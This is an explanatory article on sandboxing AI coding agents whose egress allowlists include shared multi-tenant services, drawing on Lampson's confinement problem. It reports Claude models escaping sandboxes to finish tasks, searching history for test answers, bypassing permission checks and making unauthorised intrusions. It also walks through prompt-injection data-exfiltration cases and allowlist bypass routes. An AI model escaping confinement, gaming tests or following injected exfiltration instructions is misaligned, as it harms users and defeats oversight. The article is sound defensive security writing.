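# Confining AI agent code sandboxes when the permitted network destinations are shared multi-tenant services

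## The confinement problem and the agent sandbox

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal set by a person. Coding agents do this largely by writing and running programs. They read a codebase, edit files, run the tests, read the errors and try again. Most of the code they write runs without anyone reviewing it first, so developers usually keep it in an agent sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files, programs and the network. The usual limit on network access is an egress allowlist, which lists the only destinations the sandbox may contact.

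Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes three such environments. The chat product claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the developer's machine, where operating-system features limit its writes to the project folder and block network access by default. Claude Cowork, meant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Part of the case for these boundaries is that relying on user approval worked poorly. Claude Code at first asked the user to approve every file change, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%.

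A sandbox with no network access would be easier to reason about but much less useful. The language model normally runs in its provider's data centre, so an agent whose control loop runs inside the sandbox has to send requests to the model through the provider's API. Most software depends on packages (ready-made libraries) that developers fetch from public registries such as npm or PyPI. The project's code is often stored on a code host such as GitHub, and its data in cloud storage.

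Nearly all of these are multi-tenant services, which serve many separate customers from one address. A tenant is one customer's account or organisation. The service keeps its tenants' private data apart, but they all share the address, so a sandbox that is allowed to contact it can contact every tenant's account. Many of these services let anyone open an account and upload to it, so data can leave the sandbox through a connection that the allowlist permits.

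### Lampson's borrowed program

The problem is much older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a computer user, the customer, who wants to run somebody else's program on private data and wants the program to pass nothing to anyone else. Lampson called the program a "service", which is now easily confused with internet services. Lipner's 1975 reply, *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, used the clearer phrase "borrowed program". The program's owner uses the same computer and would like to see the customer's data.

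Lampson assumed that protection systems could already stop the borrowed program from reading files it had no right to read. The remaining risk was that it would leak data the customer had deliberately given it to do its work. A customer who receives wrong output has evidence of the fault and can ask for compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Anthropic makes the same observation about agents. Once a hostile input has steered an agent into sending data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

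Lampson gave several examples of how a program can leak data to its owner. The program can store the data and return it the next time its owner calls it. It can write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner checks at intervals, or it can send a message to another program that the owner is running. It can encode a few bits in the bill, since the owner must get a copy. If the operating system stops programs from reading and writing the same file at the same time, another program can detect when a file is held open, so even a program with read-only permission can send a signal. A program can also vary how heavily it uses the processor or the disk, which changes the speed of the whole machine by an amount the owner can measure. Lampson conceded that this last channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but with encodings from information theory, a message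 can get through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

He sorted these into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the borrowed program can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the system's load.

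*The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013) describes a later scheme by the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer, who classified channels by the object that carries the information. In his scheme, an overt channel uses objects meant to hold data, such as buffers, files and input/output devices, while a covert channel uses other objects, such as file locks and flags that mark a device as busy. Lampson had counted the file-lock example as a storage channel, but Kemmerer classed it as covert. The term "covert channel" has since covered both storage and timing channels, although the researcher Wray objected that real channels often have aspects of both. Writers still distinguish overt channels, which are meant to carry data, such as a file upload, from covert channels, which can carry data although they are not meant to, such as the timing of requests.

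### Rules for confinement

Lampson wanted rules that would prevent any program from leaking data, even if some programs could no longer work. A program that tries to escape may get stuck. The first requirement is that the program keep no memory from one call to the next, since otherwise it could store the data until its owner calls it.

Given that, the rule of *total isolation* is enough: a confined program may not call any other program. A "call" means any transfer of control that the program causes, so the rule forbids requests to the operating system, including the implicit ones that come with reading a disk or sharing a processor. Lampson dismissed this rule as quite impractical.

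*Transitivity*, the relaxed version, requires the customer to either trust or confine any program that a confined program calls. In the note, trusting a program means believing that it will not leak the data or help any confined program that calls it to do so. The operating system has to meet this standard because nobody can confine it, and the file-lock and system-load examples show how hard that is.

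Some outputs are unavoidable, and for those Lampson proposed *masking*, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The customer determines even the bill, which Lampson compared to industrial purchasing, where the vendor publishes its terms, the buyer computes the sum, and the vendor can reject the order. Under a second rule, *enforcement*, the operating system must make the program's behaviour match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. Enforcement may add a lot of overhead. If the customer can accept some leakage, a less demanding option is to limit the rate at which the covert channels can carry information.

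All of this requires a list of the channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every one in a system of even moderate complexity. Lipner proposed a formal policy for storage channels. Every file and program gets a security level, and the designer tries to prove that the operating system never lets a borrowed program write in violation of the policy's rules. Lipner thought either of two rules would do. The *-property forbids a program to write to anything with a lower security level than its own. The "high water mark" rule gives each new object that a program creates the level of the most sensitive object the program has read. For channels that depend on time, Lipner suggested that each program see only a virtual clock, which advances with the program's own activity. Crowell and colleagues point out that this is hard to achieve because almost every system shares resources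 among programs, and users can perceive real time outside the machine.

Before Lipner had presented the paper, Saltzer (1975) showed in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* that one of the two storage rules, the high water mark rule, could itself create a channel. The rule allows a program that has read secrets to create new objects. If less privileged programs can detect that the objects exist, the program can send a message through the number it creates, and a number from 0 to 1,023 conveys ten bits. The *-property appears to prohibit detectable creation, so Saltzer proposed renaming it the "confinement property". A rule meant to prevent leaks can therefore create one, which is one reason to want a guarantee about the whole system, such as noninterference, the property that nothing done with secret data changes anything an outside observer can see.

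### The allowed service as the called program

In an agent sandbox, the agent's code is the borrowed program, and the customer is the person or organisation whose files and credentials the code can reach. The sandbox and the operating system beneath it act as Lampson's trusted supervisor. If there is an egress proxy, it is also part of the supervisor. The proxy is a program that the agent cannot control. All the agent's outgoing traffic must pass through it, and it can refuse or alter requests. The allowed service is a program that the confined program calls, and the outsider is another tenant of that service.

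Transitivity then requires the customer to either confine the allowed service or trust it. The customer cannot confine a code host or a storage service, which runs on its provider's machines and serves many other customers, so the customer has to trust it in both of Lampson's senses. A reputable provider may well meet the first, since it has good reason not to pass one tenant's data to another. It does not meet the second, because its ordinary business is to store what an account holder uploads and return it on request, even when the upload comes from a confined program using an outsider's credentials. Data can therefore leak without any wrongdoing by the provider. This happened with Claude Cowork, where files reached an attacker's account through Anthropic's own API, which the allowlist had to include.

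One of Lampson's simplest examples is also the closest match to the agent sandbox. A program writes a file into its owner's directory, and the owner collects it later. The whole path is overt. Research on covert channels deals with the leaks that remain after such paths are closed, so it offers little to a customer who has not yet closed them.

Masking, taken literally, is too strict for a coding agent because it would require the customer to determine the content of every request. The agent is useful largely because it composes requests that nobody wrote beforehand, such as searches, commits and prompts to the model. The customer can instead fix some parts of a request, such as the account it concerns or the kind of operation it performs, and leave the rest to the agent. How much leaks then depends on those remaining parts.

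The analogy with Lampson's borrowed program is looser in one respect. That program's owner both supplied the code and waited for the data, whereas an agent's model writes the code on the spot, usually at the customer's own request, and the outsider waiting for the data may contribute only a paragraph of text. The threat model therefore requires only an outsider who has an ordinary account on an allowed service, can read whatever arrives there, and can get some text or code in front of the agent. The outsider does not control the sandbox, the proxy or the provider. The customer does best to follow Lampson and assume the worst of the confined code, whatever the reason it misbehaves. Anthropic reasons the same way about credentials, arguing that no user, model or attacker can leak them from a sandbox they never entered.

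### How an agent's code comes to leak

The best-known cause is prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and may follow them as if they came from its user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that asks for the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack succeeds, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. For a coding agent, the hidden text may be in a software project's documentation. A connector to a code host can pass every malware check and still load a README file containing hidden instructions into the model's context.

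An agent can also cause harm that nobody asked for by misjudging how to pursue its task. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a job and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. According to the Fable 5.1 card, internal monitoring caught the underlying model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The model was trying to complete the user's task, and Anthropic found no independent goal behind the behavior. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

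More serious cases came to light in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told in the test instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, through roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January and which the company identified only in August. These were intrusions, not leaks, but they show how long a developer with complete logs can take to notice a missing boundary. Models may be becoming less inclined to leave their sandboxes. According to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic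 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is less inclined to do so in controlled tests.

Other leaks do not depend on the model's judgement. Once the agent installs a malicious package, the package can run code with whatever network access the sandbox allows. Pinning a package's version, checking its signature and reading its source help against hostile code, but Anthropic warns that these checks miss hostile text, and any outside resource may contain both. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, the company also received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented. In the most direct case, the code came from a project that the user had downloaded only to review. Anthropic changed the product so that it reads a project's settings only after the user has agreed to trust the folder. The remaining source of leaks is the user, who may direct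 the agent to leak on purpose or may pass on someone else's instruction without understanding it.

### Why developers do not rely on training alone

Developers train models to resist injected instructions, and the training works well by the usual measures. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that, in a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, a single attack attempt on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When an attacker made 100 attempts and adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was 5–6%. If the single-attempt rate held outside the benchmark, an attacker who sent one message to each of a thousand agents could still expect about one success.

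Newer models do better on some tests and worse on others. The September card for Fable 5.1 reports two tests by Gray Swan. The first used a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks that had worked in public competitions. For the second, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the current models. Gray Swan ran the second test with and without probes, which inspect what the agent's tools return and flag text that looks like an injected instruction.

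| Model | Fixed attacks: success after 1, 10 and 15 attempts | Trained attacker: scenarios breached without probes | Trained attacker: scenarios breached with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1%, 0.7%, 1.0% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4%, 3.6%, 4.8% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6%, 4.9%, 6.5% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 has the best record against the fixed attacks, but the trained attacker succeeded in more scenarios against it than against Opus 5. Anthropic calls the trained-attacker test deliberately permissive, because real attackers seldom know the target deployment and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. That reasoning is fair for a company's private set-up but weaker for a coding agent on general sale, since an attacker can buy the same product and practise attacks on it.

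Scores on a fixed set of attacks also change when the set is expanded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, and zero across 129 browser scenarios. By September, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and the rate for the same model on the expanded benchmark was 4.8%. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

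All these tests put the hostile instruction in material that the agent reads while it works. Results are far worse when the instruction arrives through the user. During a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, disguised as an ordinary request from a colleague. Most of the prompt was routine set-up, but one step had Claude read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the transfer in 24 of 25 runs. According to Anthropic, its defences in the model are based on what the user wants, and here the user had typed the instruction. The company adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

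Later training has not clearly closed this gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) places the weakness in text that staff paste in themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text in user messages among the areas where the model differs from its predecessor.

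Using a second model to monitor the agent reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Claude Code's automatic approval mode, which uses a classifier to judge each action, stops about 83% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the agent's environment could have stopped the phishing attack: file restrictions that keep the credentials out of the agent's reach, and network controls that refuse the transfer whatever the user intended. An allowlist would have blocked the transfer because the address was not on the list, but a check of the address alone would have allowed a transfer to an outsider's account on a listed service.

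## How an egress allowlist decides, and what it leaves undecided

An egress allowlist can distinguish a listed service from an unlisted one, but it usually cannot distinguish one customer's account on a listed service from another's, because the filter can read only a little of a request when it decides. Suppose a coding agent's program backs up a project to Depot, an invented storage service where anyone can open an account. Every Depot customer connects to the same host name, api.depot.example, and proves its identity with a secret key.

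### From the sandbox to the service

A command in Claude Code's sandbox has no direct route to the network. On Linux it runs in a separate network namespace with no outside connection, and on macOS the operating system blocks every connection except the one to the egress proxy. According to Anthropic's documentation, programs that ignore the proxy therefore fail even if their destination is on the allowlist. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the operating system has to enforce this because the agent's own software can check a command before it starts but cannot control the programs that command launches.

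To connect to api.depot.example, a program needs its numerical address, which is looked up in the domain name system (DNS). If the filter is a firewall that checks addresses, the program does the lookup itself, and the firewall compares the resulting address with its rules. These rules go out of date because online services change their addresses, which is why Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, argues that agents need filters that work on host names. The lookup is itself a message that leaves the sandbox, and NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through designated, trusted DNS servers.

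An egress proxy looks up addresses on the program's behalf. The backup program asks the proxy to connect it to api.depot.example, and the proxy compares that name with the allowlist. If the name passes, Claude Code's proxy looks up the address and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses, such as those of the user's own machine. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, makes a similar check, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls best-effort because the address behind a host name can change between the check and the connection. To prevent this, the proxy would have to connect only to the address it had checked.

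Once the connection is open, the program and Depot set up a session encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. The proxy passes the encrypted data along and can record when it flows and how much, but it can't read the operation, the secret key or the file. It also relies on the program to supply the host name. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach hosts that are not on the list.

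A proxy can instead decrypt the traffic. The program's encrypted session ends at the proxy, which reads the request and opens a second session to the service. This works only if the programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate, and whoever runs the proxy can read every credential that passes through it.

| Filter | Destination address | Host name | Operation, credential and content |
|---|---|---|---|
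| Firewall that checks addresses | Visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Proxy that relays encrypted traffic | Visible | Visible, as the program states it | Not visible |
| Proxy that decrypts traffic | Visible | Visible | Visible |

A proxy that decrypts traffic can make further checks, but only if it is set up to do so. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic so that the proxy can replace dummy credentials with real ones, but Anthropic states that this setting adds no content filtering. Customers who want stronger checks can run their own proxy, but Claude Code's domain list then stops applying to the traffic they send through it, so their proxy has to enforce the list as well as any new rules.

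Depot reads the whole request and stores the file in the account that the key belongs to. Unless the customer has made a special arrangement with Depot, the service cannot determine which account the sandbox's owner meant the program to use. The proxy handles only that owner's traffic, but it cannot read which account a request concerns.

### Why a host test cannot separate accounts

The relevant parts of a request are its host, credential, operation and content. An allowlist is a set of hosts, and it permits a request if and only if the request's host is in the set. The other three parts don't affect the decision, so any two requests to the same host get the same result. On Depot, the credential determines the account, so no allowlist can permit requests to the customer's account while refusing requests to an outsider's.

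Three requests to Depot show the consequence:

| Request | Host | Credential | Operation | Content | Allowlist's verdict | What the customer wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | api.depot.example | Customer's | Download | Test data | Permit | Permit |
| Backup | api.depot.example | Customer's | Upload | Project archive | Permit | Permit |
| Leak | api.depot.example | Outsider's | Upload | Project archive | Permit | Refuse |

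If the customer removes Depot from the allowlist, the leak stops, but so do the fetch and the backup. Decrypting the traffic doesn't change any of the decisions if the rule still checks only the host. Banning uploads would stop both the backup and the leak, and a content scan would find the same archive in each. The two differ only in their credential, so a rule that checks the credential could separate them.

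An attacker can get their own key into the sandbox by including it in the hostile text that asks for the upload. The Claude Cowork leak worked this way. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide from a security firm, therefore tells customers to check whether a service would accept uploads under an attacker's key.

Anyone can open a Depot account, so an allowlist that includes Depot lets code in the sandbox send data to anyone. By Lampson's transitivity rule, the list confines the agent's code only if every service on the list also confines it. Adding a host can allow new data flows without blocking any existing ones.

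The argument does not apply to every listed host. If only the publisher can write to a download site, and the site shows visitors nothing about each other, an outsider has no account there in which to collect the data. The customer still has to trust the publisher, who could read what visitors send.

Allowlists are still useful. Without one, an attacker can use any server on the internet to receive data and control the sandbox remotely. NVIDIA's security testers list egress control as mandatory for this reason, and say that blocking arbitrary sites prevents data theft unless the attacker has further exploits. That holds when only the customer can write to the listed services, but if the list includes a service like Depot, the attacker needs only an account there to receive the data.

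### When the filter fails to apply its list

Other leaks happen because the filter does not enforce its list. In November 2025 Anthropic fixed a fault in Claude Code's sandbox library that, according to an advisory in GitLab's database, could let sandboxed code make network requests outside the sandbox. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), Anthropic fixed another fault in March 2026 that could have let traffic reach unauthorised destinations. In October, Smalley's *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (2026) reported that the security startup AIR had found a filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a tool for running code in isolation, that could let agents send data outside the approved networks.

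Faults of this kind can go unnoticed for a long time. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Aonan Guan, the researcher who reported the later Claude Code fault, says it had been present since the sandbox's general release in October 2025. Guan also objected that Anthropic had not warned Claude Code's users about the earlier fault. Anthropic replied that its team had found and fixed the later fault before Guan reported it.

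Repairing the filter fixes an enforcement fault, but a repaired filter would still permit the leak to Depot because Depot is on the list. A customer can test for enforcement faults by trying to reach unlisted hosts from inside the sandbox. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, did this for Boundary-Bench, their benchmark of coding agents under security restrictions. Before each run, automatic probes confirmed that every restriction worked, tried several ways around it and checked that permitted operations still succeeded. If a required probe failed, the researchers discarded the sandbox and started another. Such probes would not reveal the leak to Depot, because a filter that allows it is working as configured.

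Other traffic bypasses the filter by design. Claude Code's sandbox covers the agent's shell commands, but not its web-fetching tool or the local servers that connect it to other software. The sandbox's domain list does not limit the web-fetching tool. The firewall around GitHub's Copilot agent has a similar gap because it covers only processes the agent starts through its shell tool. Claude Code also runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox cannot start, unless the user or an administrator has changed that setting. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole development environment, including everything it launches.

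### Host names that identify an account

A host test can separate accounts if each account has its own host name. Cloud storage services often let customers put the name of a bucket, a container for files, either in the host name or later in the web address, after a host name that all customers share. A host test can distinguish one bucket from another only when the bucket's name is in the host name.

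Claude Science, Anthropic's application for researchers, uses this distinction. Its sandbox always blocks the shared host names of Amazon's, Google's and Cloudflare's storage services, and according to Anthropic, the block cannot be lifted by users or through configuration. But users can allowlist a bucket that has its own host name. An exact entry limits uploads to that bucket, whichever credential the request carries. An outsider can then collect the data only if the bucket's settings allow it.

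A wildcard entry removes this protection. The entry `*.amazonaws.com` matches every host name that ends in amazonaws.com, and any Amazon cloud customer can create a bucket with such a name. A developer who lists the wildcard to reach one bucket therefore permits uploads to all of them. PromptArmor gives the same warning about Microsoft's Azure, where customers can choose names for their virtual machines as well as their storage, and advises listing the one host name the agent needs.

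The same entry can mean different things in different products. In Codex, `example.com` matches only that exact host, `*.example.com` matches only its subdomains, and `**.example.com` matches both. In the Copilot agent's firewall, a plain domain also covers all its subdomains, and GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes the same behaviour for the company's automated agent workflows. An administrator who copies a plain domain from Codex to one of GitHub's products may therefore allow access to every customer with a subdomain there, instead of to a single host.

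GitHub's Copilot firewall also accepts a full web address as an entry, which limits requests to one path on the host. Such a rule could separate accounts on a service that puts the account's name in the path. In HTTPS traffic, though, the path is encrypted, so the filter has to decrypt the traffic to apply the rule.

### The lists that vendors supply

Most customers base their allowlist on the vendor's defaults, which vary a good deal. Codex turns network access off by default. In its cloud version, set-up scripts can use the whole internet to install software, but the agent then works offline unless the customer enables access. Customers who enable it can choose a preset called "Common dependencies", a list of about 70 domains that includes github.com, gitlab.com, npmjs.org, google.com and azure.com. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns that enabling access exposes the environment to prompt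 injection and to theft of code or secrets, and recommends allowing only the domains and kinds of request that the work needs.

Claude Code's allowlist starts empty on a user's own machine, and the product normally asks for approval when a command needs a new domain. New cloud environments instead start with a long default list that includes code hosts, package registries and the wildcards `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com` and `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com`. The list itself therefore permits traffic to any customer of Amazon's, Google's or Cloudflare's storage services. It also names `storage.googleapis.com`, one of the shared hosts that Claude Science always blocks. A general coding agent may have more reason to download from such hosts than a research application does, but an entry that allows downloads also allows uploads.

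In these cloud sessions, Anthropic also sends GitHub traffic through a separate proxy that holds the user's real credentials and answers API requests only for repositories attached to the session. The github.com entry on the allowlist therefore does not determine which of those requests are answered. Other internet traffic passes through a security proxy meant to stop malicious requests and abuse.

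Other vendors make similar choices. The coding agent Kiro includes amazonaws.com in its "Common dependencies" level, according to *Internet Access*. Docker's *Policies* says that the "Balanced" policy for its agent sandboxes covers AI providers' APIs, package managers, code hosts and container registries. One vendor's list can also spread to other products. Coder's *Agent Firewall* refers customers to Anthropic's default list for basic recommendations, and Boundary-Bench adapted its list from the same source.

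The vendors warn about broad entries. Anthropic says that allowing a domain such as github.com can create paths for stealing data. Docker gives the same example and notes that its filter does not inspect the contents of traffic. Docker advises, "Only allow domains you trust with your data". This covers only half of what Lampson meant by trust, because the service must also not help a confined program leak data.

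Vendors have also become more cautious. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* announced Claude Code's sandbox and said it ensured that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". The current documentation says the sandbox reduces risk but "is not a complete isolation boundary". GitHub likewise says its firewall protects against common scenarios but that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

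A customer who allows a package registry for downloads can unintentionally allow uploads too, because a host test does not distinguish between them. Organisations allow npm so that agents can install libraries, but anyone with a free npm account can publish a package there. PromptArmor warns that hostile instructions could lead an agent to publish private data in a package that the attacker can read.

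### What a strict policy costs

A shorter allowlist closes some of these paths, but it may also stop the agent from doing its work. Boundary-Bench gives some idea of how much the agent's work suffers. Davidovich and colleagues tested twelve pairs of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. Each pair attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, three times under each of three policies.

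The control policy gave the agent administrator rights, a writable file system and unrestricted network access. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strictest policy also made most of the file system read-only, removed further privileges and sent all traffic through a proxy with an allowlist of 205 domains. About fifteen entries were wildcards, such as `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, and the list also included GitHub, GitLab and the main package registries. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so the agents encountered them only as ordinary error messages.

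Under the strictest policy, every pair succeeded less often and cost more to run. Success rates fell by between 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 and 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Costs rose by between 16.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 167.3% for Grok 4.5, where the extra spending preserved most of the success rate. Small differences between the pairs mean little because each task had only three trials and these figures have no confidence intervals.

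Part of the fall in success came from seven tasks that the policy made impossible. Six require writing to parts of the file system that the policy made read-only. The seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, a host for AI models and datasets, which was not on the allowlist. On the remaining 82 tasks, success fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

The benchmark does not isolate the network rule's effect on task success, because the strictest policy also restricted files and privileges. Across all twelve pairs, success on the 82 possible tasks was 72.5% under the control policy, 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% under the strictest policy. About three-quarters of the drop came from removing administrator rights, while the network was still open. On its own, the network rule might lower success by more than the remaining 1.8 points, because some of the tasks it would block may already have failed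 for lack of administrator rights.

The agents often ran into the network rule. Of 2,051 strict-policy trials with complete records, 675 included at least one refused operation, and 500 included a refused network request. Those 500 trials averaged 10.5 refused network requests each. The agents rarely gave up early. On the 82 possible tasks, early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs, while many more runs ended in a timeout or a wrong answer. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 runs on two tasks closely and traced almost all the extra cost to workarounds, such as building a tool from source when its usual download was blocked.

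Workarounds often succeeded because the listed services host so much of other people's material. The benchmark's own solutions to the tasks use 30 domains, and the researchers deliberately left 21 of them off the list. Even so, the network rule alone made only the Hugging Face file task impossible. For every other missing download, an equivalent was available from a listed host. One task needs a model that normally comes from Hugging Face, and the researchers found an identical copy on Amazon's storage service, which the `*.amazonaws.com` entry let the agent reach. The same entry would permit an upload to any Amazon customer's bucket, but Boundary-Bench measured how much the restrictions reduced performance and did not test for leaks.

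## Tying each request to the permitted account

On Anthropic's API, as on Depot, the key in a request determines the account. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that Claude's code interpreter, which runs code for claude.ai, could upload a user's data to an outsider's account on that API. In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same leak in Claude Cowork, which had been released two days earlier. Both allowlists permitted the API, which Cowork needs to function.

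Anthropic first treated the leak as a question of model behavior. Rehberger reported it on 25 October, and the company closed the report an hour later as out of scope. Anthropic reversed that decision after Rehberger published the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. Rehberger blamed the default network settings and suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. PromptArmor's results support that view. Its main demonstration used Claude Haiku, but a second one succeeded against Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, so a stronger model would not have been enough to fix the problem. In mid-January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

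When Anthropic described the repair in May, it also said it had previously treated an allowlist entry as a statement that a destination was safe to contact. It now suggests treating an entry as a "capability grant", which gives the sandbox every function reachable at that domain. Listing the API so that Claude could reach its model also allowed uploads to anyone's Anthropic account. A customer who reviews an entry therefore has to consider everything the service can do, and for which accounts. The grant can also grow when the provider adds a feature, even if nobody edits the list.

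### Checking the credential

Credential pinning narrows the grant to one account. The proxy lets a request through only if it carries the credential issued to that sandbox.

In Cowork, the virtual machine receives a token that lasts for one session and has fewer permissions than the user's credentials, which stay in the keychain on the user's computer. When a program in the virtual machine calls Anthropic's API, a proxy intercepts the request, decrypts it and compares its credential with the session's token. The proxy forwards the request only if the two match, so it refuses even a valid key that belongs to another customer.

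The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere on the sandbox's behalf. Such a fetch would start in the provider's data centre, so neither the proxy nor the allowlist could restrict where it goes.

The new rule permits a request if and only if its host is on the list and its credential is the sandbox's own. In the Depot example, the rule allows the fetch and the backup and blocks the leak. Because the proxy does not need to determine why the agent is uploading something, the rule works equally well whether the model has followed hidden instructions or a user has pasted in an attacker's prompt.

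Cowork's fix checks credentials on requests to Anthropic's API. Rehberger had warned in October that other domains on the code interpreter's default list might permit similar leaks, and the check does not cover those domains.

### Where the check has to run

Anthropic could not simply have made this check on its servers. The upload has a valid key and stores a file in the key owner's account, as an ordinary customer request would, and nothing in it shows that it came from another customer's Cowork session. A proxy in the virtual machine can make the check because it has the session's token to compare with the key. A provider could make the check on its servers only if the request, or the network it came from, identified the customer whose sandbox sent it. Some cloud providers' organisation-wide restrictions work this way.

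This reasoning rules out running the proxy on the provider's servers, but the proxy does not have to run inside the virtual machine. A proxy on the user's computer, just outside the virtual machine, could make the same comparison and would be harder for the agent's code to attack. Anthropic reports that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's operating system and would still work if an agent took full control of that system. The other four depend on the operating system, and a proxy inside the virtual machine appears to have the same weakness.

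In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) argues against putting monitoring next to the agent, because code with administrator rights could kill the monitor, starve it of resources or feed it false information. Ghosh's sandbox is a virtual machine with no network card, and its traffic can leave only through a program on the host computer. That arrangement suits an egress proxy better because the agent doesn't control the host.

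### Keeping the credential out of the sandbox

In its guidance on secure deployment, Anthropic recommends keeping the key out of the sandbox and having a proxy outside it add the key to each request. A program in the sandbox sends its request without a key, or with a placeholder if the program cannot start without one. The proxy identifies the sandbox, looks up the key for the requested service, adds it to the request and forwards the request.

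A relay that serves many sandboxes needs a reliable way to identify them. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by simedw, describes a production set-up in which each run presents the proxy with a token that identifies the customer and the run's permissions. The agent can read this token, but the token expires fairly quickly.

A service can also reveal the real key by repeating it in a reply, such as an error message. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the Docker sandbox proxy masks certain keys in replies but cannot recognise every form in which a service might return one.

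Keeping the customer's key secret does not by itself stop a request that carries somebody else's. The outcome depends on what the relay does with a credential that is already in the request. For an upload to Depot, there are three possibilities:

| What the proxy does | Upload with the sandbox's own token or placeholder | Upload with an outsider's key |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses every credential except the sandbox's | Reaches the customer's account | Refused |
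| Overwrites whatever credential the request carries | Reaches the customer's account | Reaches the customer's account |
| Replaces its own placeholder and leaves other credentials alone | Reaches the customer's account | Reaches the outsider's account |

Cowork's proxy refuses other credentials. Docker's proxy overwrites the authentication header on encrypted requests to the services in its configuration, so an outsider's key in that header never reaches the service. Ghosh's proxy replaces a placeholder with the real key in one named header, and only when the host name matches exactly. It also blocks the placeholder and the real key if they appear anywhere else in traffic it can read. These rules protect the customer's key well, but Ghosh says the system controls which hosts an agent can reach, not what it sends them.

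According to Anthropic, the git program in a Claude Code cloud session holds a credential of limited scope, which a GitHub proxy verifies and exchanges for the user's real token. The proxy also refuses API requests about repositories outside the session, even if the credential is valid. These restrictions are inconvenient for users because the proxy rejects GitHub's GraphQL interface entirely, which breaks common commands for handling pull requests and issues, and refuses source archives from public repositories that the user has not attached.

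For other services, customers of these cloud sessions can store a "network secret", a key that Anthropic's proxy adds to requests after they leave the virtual machine. Storing one also lets the sandbox reach the service's host, in most cases even if the allowlist would have blocked it. The proxy never adds these keys to requests for Anthropic's API or the main public package registries.

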